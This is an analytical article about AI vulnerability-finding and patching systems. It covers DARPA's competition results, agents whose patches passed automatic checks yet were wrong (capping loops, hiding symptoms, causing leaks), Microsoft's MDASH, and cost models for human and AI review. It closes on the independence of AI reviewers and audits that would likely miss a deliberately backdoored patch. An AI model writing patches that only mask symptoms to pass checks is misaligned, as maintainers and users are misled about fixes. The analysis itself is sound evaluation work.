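| System | PoCs run before submission | Project tests | AI judge | Fuzzing of the patched program | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | All | Yes | Yes | No | 31 of 37 (84%) |
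| Buttercup | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Yes | No | No | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| RoboDuck | All | Yes | No | No | 20 of 63 (32%) |
| FuzzingBrain | Up to 5 | Yes | Only for patches without a PoC | 25 seconds, only for patches without a PoC | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Artiphishell | Up to 20 per vulnerability | Yes | Yes | 5 minutes | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| BugBuster | All | No | No | No | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Lacrosse | One | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 (33%) |

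If a team submitted two good patches for one flaw, the organisers counted the extra one as inaccurate. They didn't count a patch that failed the functional tests either way, so the last column doesn't show how many patches were wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues trace the low figures for RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain to bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges, probably from generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates.

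All 11 of Artiphishell's patches were good, which is encouraging for fuzzing after the patch, but 11 is a small sample. A system that produced bad patches 24 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of getting 11 good ones in a row. The systems also attempted different vulnerabilities, so we can't tell from the table how much any single check contributed.

Some checks rejected valid findings. One planted flaw in systemd, a set of Linux system programs, caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each PoC 100 times by default, but systems that ran each PoC only once discarded valid ones. In shadowsocks, a network program, five overflows occurred in one long function and differed only by line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as duplicates. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a different sanitizer from the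 usual one, and only Buttercup handled it.

Reliability affected the scores as much as the choice of checks did. Buttercup and RoboDuck both stopped working partway through the final. Lacrosse generated more than 1,200 PoCs for one vulnerability and then crashed because it ran out of resources. BugBuster had a bug in its patch submission code. Atlantis kept running throughout and won with 392.8 points, nearly 80 percent more than Buttercup.

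### Judging thirteen alerts

During the final, the organisers also sent the systems 13 alerts in the format static-analysis tools use. Each described a possible flaw at a particular place in the code but included no PoC. Eight of the 13 were valid.

| System | Method | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| BugBuster | Ask an AI judge, and look for a matching PoC if the judge is unsure | 10 |
| Artiphishell | Ask an AI judge | 9 |
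| FuzzingBrain | Look for a matching PoC, then ask an AI judge, but only ever answer "valid" | 7 |
| Atlantis | Answer "valid" if a PoC matches, otherwise give no answer | 6 |
| RoboDuck | Compare with its own list of suspected bugs | 5 |
| Buttercup | Answer "valid" if a PoC matches, otherwise give no answer | 1 |
| Lacrosse | Ask an AI judge | 0 |

Calling every alert valid would have scored 8, so the AI judges that scored 9 and 10 did only slightly better. The systems that relied on PoCs could not reject any alert, because failing to find a PoC doesn't show that a flaw is absent. One of them, Atlantis, also wrongly matched PoCs to two of the invalid alerts, which shows that a crash near the place a report names may have a different cause.

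Thirteen alerts are too few to rank the methods.

### Differences between C and Java

After the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the planted vulnerabilities, in runs of up to six hours on 16 processor cores per harness. It found 30 of the 40 in C (75 percent) but only 4 of the 23 in Java (17 percent). Java programs often expect highly structured input, such as a valid spreadsheet or XML file, and a random change usually makes the file unreadable, so it never reaches the flawed code. Several of the Java flaws also caused long delays or memory exhaustion, which slow a fuzzer. The Java programs also had poorer starting inputs.

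The competing systems found 14 Java vulnerabilities that the fuzzer had missed, compared with 8 in C. Their language models could read the code and work out what input it required. One flaw, for example, could be reached only through a PDF containing a particular kind of form. According to DARPA, the systems ended with similar success rates in the two languages.

For seven of the Java flaws, neither the competing systems nor two patching agents that the researchers tested afterwards produced a valid patch. Four of the seven were infinite loops. A program stuck in a loop doesn't crash at a particular line, so a patching agent has little information about where the mistake is.

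Another of the seven was a disguised backdoor that crashed the program. The organisers had also planted backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in hacking games, and the two later agents easily removed these by deleting the labelled code. A real attacker wouldn't add a label, so the disguised backdoor is better evidence of how agents would handle a real one, though it is only one case.

### Patches that passed every automatic check

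The two patching agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent specialised in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers ran each agent three times on each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, giving it a working PoC and the sanitizer's output. Two reviewers independently checked the patches that built, stopped the PoC and passed the functional tests.

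| Agent | Vulnerabilities with a patch that passed the automatic checks | With a valid patch | With only wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (46%) |

These figures appear to count each vulnerability once, using the best of three runs, so the share of wrong results among individual patches may be higher. The figures are close to the 42 percent in PVBench and 45 percent in PatchBench, although the three studies used different programs, models and definitions of a correct patch.

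Some of the patches hid the symptom. When a program was stuck in a loop, an agent would often add a fixed limit on the number of rounds without correcting the reason the loop never stopped. Others damaged the output, such as a patch to the image library libavif that gave edge pixels the wrong colours because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels used to convert each one. A patch to systemd stopped the program from freeing the same block of memory twice by removing a call that frees memory, but this caused a memory leak.

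A patch to the network analyser Wireshark used the length stated in the packet instead of the length the program had verified. This is nearly the same mistake as the one in the photograph reader, and to avoid it an agent would have needed to know which of two similar numbers was reliable.

### Microsoft's MDASH pipeline

Taesoo Kim, who led the Atlantis team and co-wrote the competition analysis, now runs Microsoft's security scanner MDASH. The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes how the scanner works. It analyses a program's code to find where an attacker might get in, and "auditor" agents flag possible flaws. Separate "debater" agents argue about each one, the system merges duplicates, and a final group of agents tries to prove that each flaw exists. The scanner uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models.

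Microsoft says MDASH found 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, all of which the company has since patched. It also says the system found all 21 flaws planted in a private test driver, with no false alarms. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft did not publish a false-alarm rate for the Windows scan or say how many candidates it examined to find the 16. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out how much checking each real flaw took.

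Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that in a later trial, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the stages of the process. All the numbers come from the companies.

| Stage | What was left |
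|---|---|
| A Microsoft model scans the code | Thousands of findings |
| GitHub removes duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers check findings by hand and work out fixes | 99 private reports |
| Maintainers fix the flaws, by 15 November 2026 | 55 fixed |
| Projects release the fixes | 14 released |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5 percent of the findings became reports. Many of the rest were duplicates, so they were not necessarily all false. To judge the filter, an outsider would also need to know how many real flaws it discarded. Maintainers had limited time, so the 44 reports without a fix were not necessarily wrong either. A maintainer of Netty, a Java networking library, said the bottleneck was no longer finding vulnerabilities but fixing them.

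The researchers spent about two days on manual checks for each project. If one person did the checks in two working days per project, the six projects took 96 hours, or about an hour per report. If all seven researchers spent two days on each project, they took 672 hours, or nearly seven hours per report. Neither total is enough time to read thousands of findings carefully, so the automatic stages must have removed most of them.

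This work saved maintainers some time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that it usually took 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that reports with a checked suggestion made this much more efficient. But the companies still paid for the checking, which benefited six well-known projects.

Google and OpenAI have similar programmes. Google already uses CodeMender, an AI tool from Google DeepMind, to protect its own systems, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*, and has promised it to open-source maintainers. OpenAI's Daybreak also covers finding, validating and fixing vulnerabilities. A company's use of its own tool is weak evidence that the tool is accurate unless the company also says how many of the tool's patches engineers rejected.

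### Two person-weeks of checking

In the trial of the two patching agents, checking the patches cost more than writing them. Model fees came to $119.53 for Claude Code and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval, about $341 in all. The manual review took two person-weeks, which comes to $6,000 if a week is 40 hours and an expert's time is assumed to cost $75 an hour. That is almost 18 times the fees, and the review would cost more than the fees at any rate above about $4.27 an hour.

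| | Total | Per valid result (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $341 | $5 |
| Manual review at $75 an hour | $6,000 | $94 |
| Both | $6,341 | $99 |

The researchers needed reliable labels for a study, so two people judged each patch independently. The programs ranged from a small image library to Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. A maintainer doing routine review of a familiar program would probably be faster, but the researchers had the organisers' own account of each planted flaw, which a maintainer facing a new vulnerability doesn't have.

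The fees also leave out the cost of finding the vulnerabilities, since the agents received working PoCs. In the competition, where the systems had to find the flaws themselves, the seven teams spent about $355,000 on computing and model fees. They produced 99 accurate patches, many of them for the same flaws, at an average of about $3,600 each, excluding the cost of review.

DARPA gives a much lower figure of about $152 per competition task and compares it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Dividing the teams' spending by seven teams and 53 challenges gives about $960, so DARPA must count tasks in some other way. The comparison with bounties also leaves out the cost to the receiving project of paying people to judge the system's output.

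### The cost of a correct patch

A project that wants good patches should look at the cost of each correct patch it accepts, not the cost of each one it generates. Let G be the total cost of generating a batch of patches, C the cost of the automatic checks and R the cost of human review. Y is the number of correct patches accepted, W is the number of wrong ones accepted, and L is the average harm from a wrong one. Then

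cost per correct patch = (G + C + R) ÷ Y + L · W ÷ Y

The harm from a bad fix includes the work of finding and redoing it, and any damage attackers do in the meantime. It is the hardest quantity to estimate.

Suppose a project generates 100 patches, and each costs $3 to generate and test, close to the price of an attempt in the 1Password study. On average in PatchBench, 83 percent of patches stopped the original PoC and 45 percent passed every check, so assume that 83 of the project's patches pass the basic checks and 45 of those are right. A person reviews all 83 at $75 each, accepts the 45 right ones, and fails to catch one in five of the 38 wrong ones. Assume also that each wrong patch does $1,000 of harm.

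Generation and automatic checks then cost $300, review costs $6,225, and accepting an average of 7.6 wrong patches costs $7,600. Together, these come to $314 per correct patch. Making generation and automatic checks free would save less than $7 per correct patch, since nearly all the cost comes from reviewing patches and accepting wrong ones.

The one-in-five miss rate is an assumption, and real reviewers may do worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five opinions on each. All five agreed on only 118 (62 percent). The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, but the result suggests that a single opinion is often unreliable.

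### When another automatic check pays

The same project could compare each patched program with the old one before human review. In Sarker and Lahiri's tests, such a comparison flagged 64 percent of wrong patches and 18 percent of good ones. Suppose the comparison costs $1 per patch and the project discards every patch it flags.

| | Without the comparison | With it | With it, if it catches only mistakes the reviewer would have caught |
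|---|---|---|---|
| Patches to review | 83 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Correct patches accepted | 45 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Wrong patches accepted | 7.6 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Generation and automatic checks | $300 | $383 | $383 |
| Human review | $6,225 | $3,794 | $3,794 |
| Harm | $7,600 | $2,736 | $7,600 |
| Cost per correct patch | $314 | $187 | $319 |

In the middle column, the extra check is well worth its price even though it discards eight good patches. More generally, suppose a further check receives N patches and rejects E wrong ones and F right ones. Let h be the cost of one human review, V the current cost per correct patch, and D the drop in the number of wrong patches finally accepted. The check pays if its price per patch is less than

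[ h · (E + F) + L · D − V · F ] ÷ N

The terms in brackets are the review time the comparison saves, the harm it prevents and the cost of replacing the good patches it discards. In the example, the comparison is worth up to $57 per patch. If wrong patches did no harm, it would still be worth up to $15 because of the review time it saves.

The last column shows what happens if the comparison and the reviewer miss the same wrong patches. The only wrong patches the comparison then removes are ones the reviewer would have rejected anyway, so it saves review time but prevents no harm. Replacing the good patches it discards costs slightly more than the review time it saves, so the comparison would lose money even if it were free to run.

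The savings from a check also depend on how many patches it rejects. Shen and colleagues report that in PatchBench, an average of 24.5 percent of patches failed the output comparison and 4.3 percent failed the check for new sanitizer errors. At $75 per review, rejecting those patches early saves about $18 per patch tested with the output comparison and $3 with the sanitizer check. Both checks are probably cheap enough to be worth running once someone has prepared the test inputs, though the output comparison also needs a reference patch.

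A project may also want to keep a patch that a check flags if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, because discarding a good patch leaves users exposed while the system writes another. A person should then review the flagged patch, which avoids the delay but takes review time that discarding the patch would have saved.

### If checking becomes cheaper too

Cheaper AI scanning will probably produce more findings to judge. This would be true even if AI systems soon took over review from people and checked patches as cheaply as they write them, as an optimist might expect. Microsoft expects its newest security model to cut the cost of an MDASH scan by about half, according to MeriTalk's *Microsoft Offers Government Access to AI Security Scanner*. Government agencies have more code than they can currently scan, so they would probably use the saving to scan more of it.

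Replacing the reviewer with an AI would save much more if the AI missed no more wrong patches. In the example, an AI reviewer that cost $3 per patch and missed the same one in five wrong patches would cut the cost of a correct patch from $314 to $181. If it missed half, as GPT-5.5 did with about half the flaws in Airbnb's pull requests, 19 wrong patches would get through and the cost would rise to $434. At that miss rate, the AI reviewer is cheaper only if a wrong patch does less than about $520 of harm. That might be true of a small internal tool, but not of a library that millions of people use.

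A project can catch more mistakes by using several AI reviewers, but only if they don't all miss the same ones. Microsoft's case for MDASH depends on that condition. Microsoft says a finding becomes more credible when an auditor flags a flaw and a debater can't refute it. How much more credible depends on how often the debater fails to refute false findings.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 findings are real, and the debater keeps 90 of them. If it also keeps 270 of the 900 false findings, a quarter of the remaining findings are real. If it shares the auditor's misunderstandings and keeps 720 false findings, only 11 percent are real, compared with 10 percent before the debate. In an extreme example of shared misunderstanding, more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed the imaginary OpenSSL flaw.

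MDASH's proof stage helps because a crash or a successful attack doesn't depend on either agent's opinion. No run of the program can prove that a patch is correct, so an automatic patch checker needs other sources of independence. It should work from the code and the maintainers' account of the flaw, not the patch author's explanation, and use tests that the author hasn't seen and can't change. DARPA's organisers did much of this by testing each patch with rivals' PoCs and keeping some of the functional tests private.

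Using a model from another company as the second reviewer may help, but a project should measure the benefit. It can plant known mistakes in a set of patches and count how many both reviewers miss.

The measurements also go out of date, because a checker that works well on one model's patches may do worse on the next model's. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a test of nine automatic checkers on 1,988 patches from a repair tool that was new to them. Only 83 of the patches were correct. The checkers that relied on learned patterns or on similarity did worse than before, and those that ran the program wrongly rejected some complex fixes.

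For these reasons, people would still have to audit some of what an automatic checker accepts. If they examine 300 randomly chosen accepted patches and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the accepted patches are wrong, assuming their own review is reliable. If each review takes an hour, the audit costs $22,500, or $2.25 per patch when spread over 10,000 patches, which is less than it costs to generate one. Human checking can therefore be cheap for ordinary mistakes, as long as the project repeats the audit when the model or the type of patch changes.

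An audit like this is unlikely to catch a backdoor. If one of the 10,000 patches contains a deliberate flaw, a random sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including that patch, and the reviewer would still have to notice the flaw.
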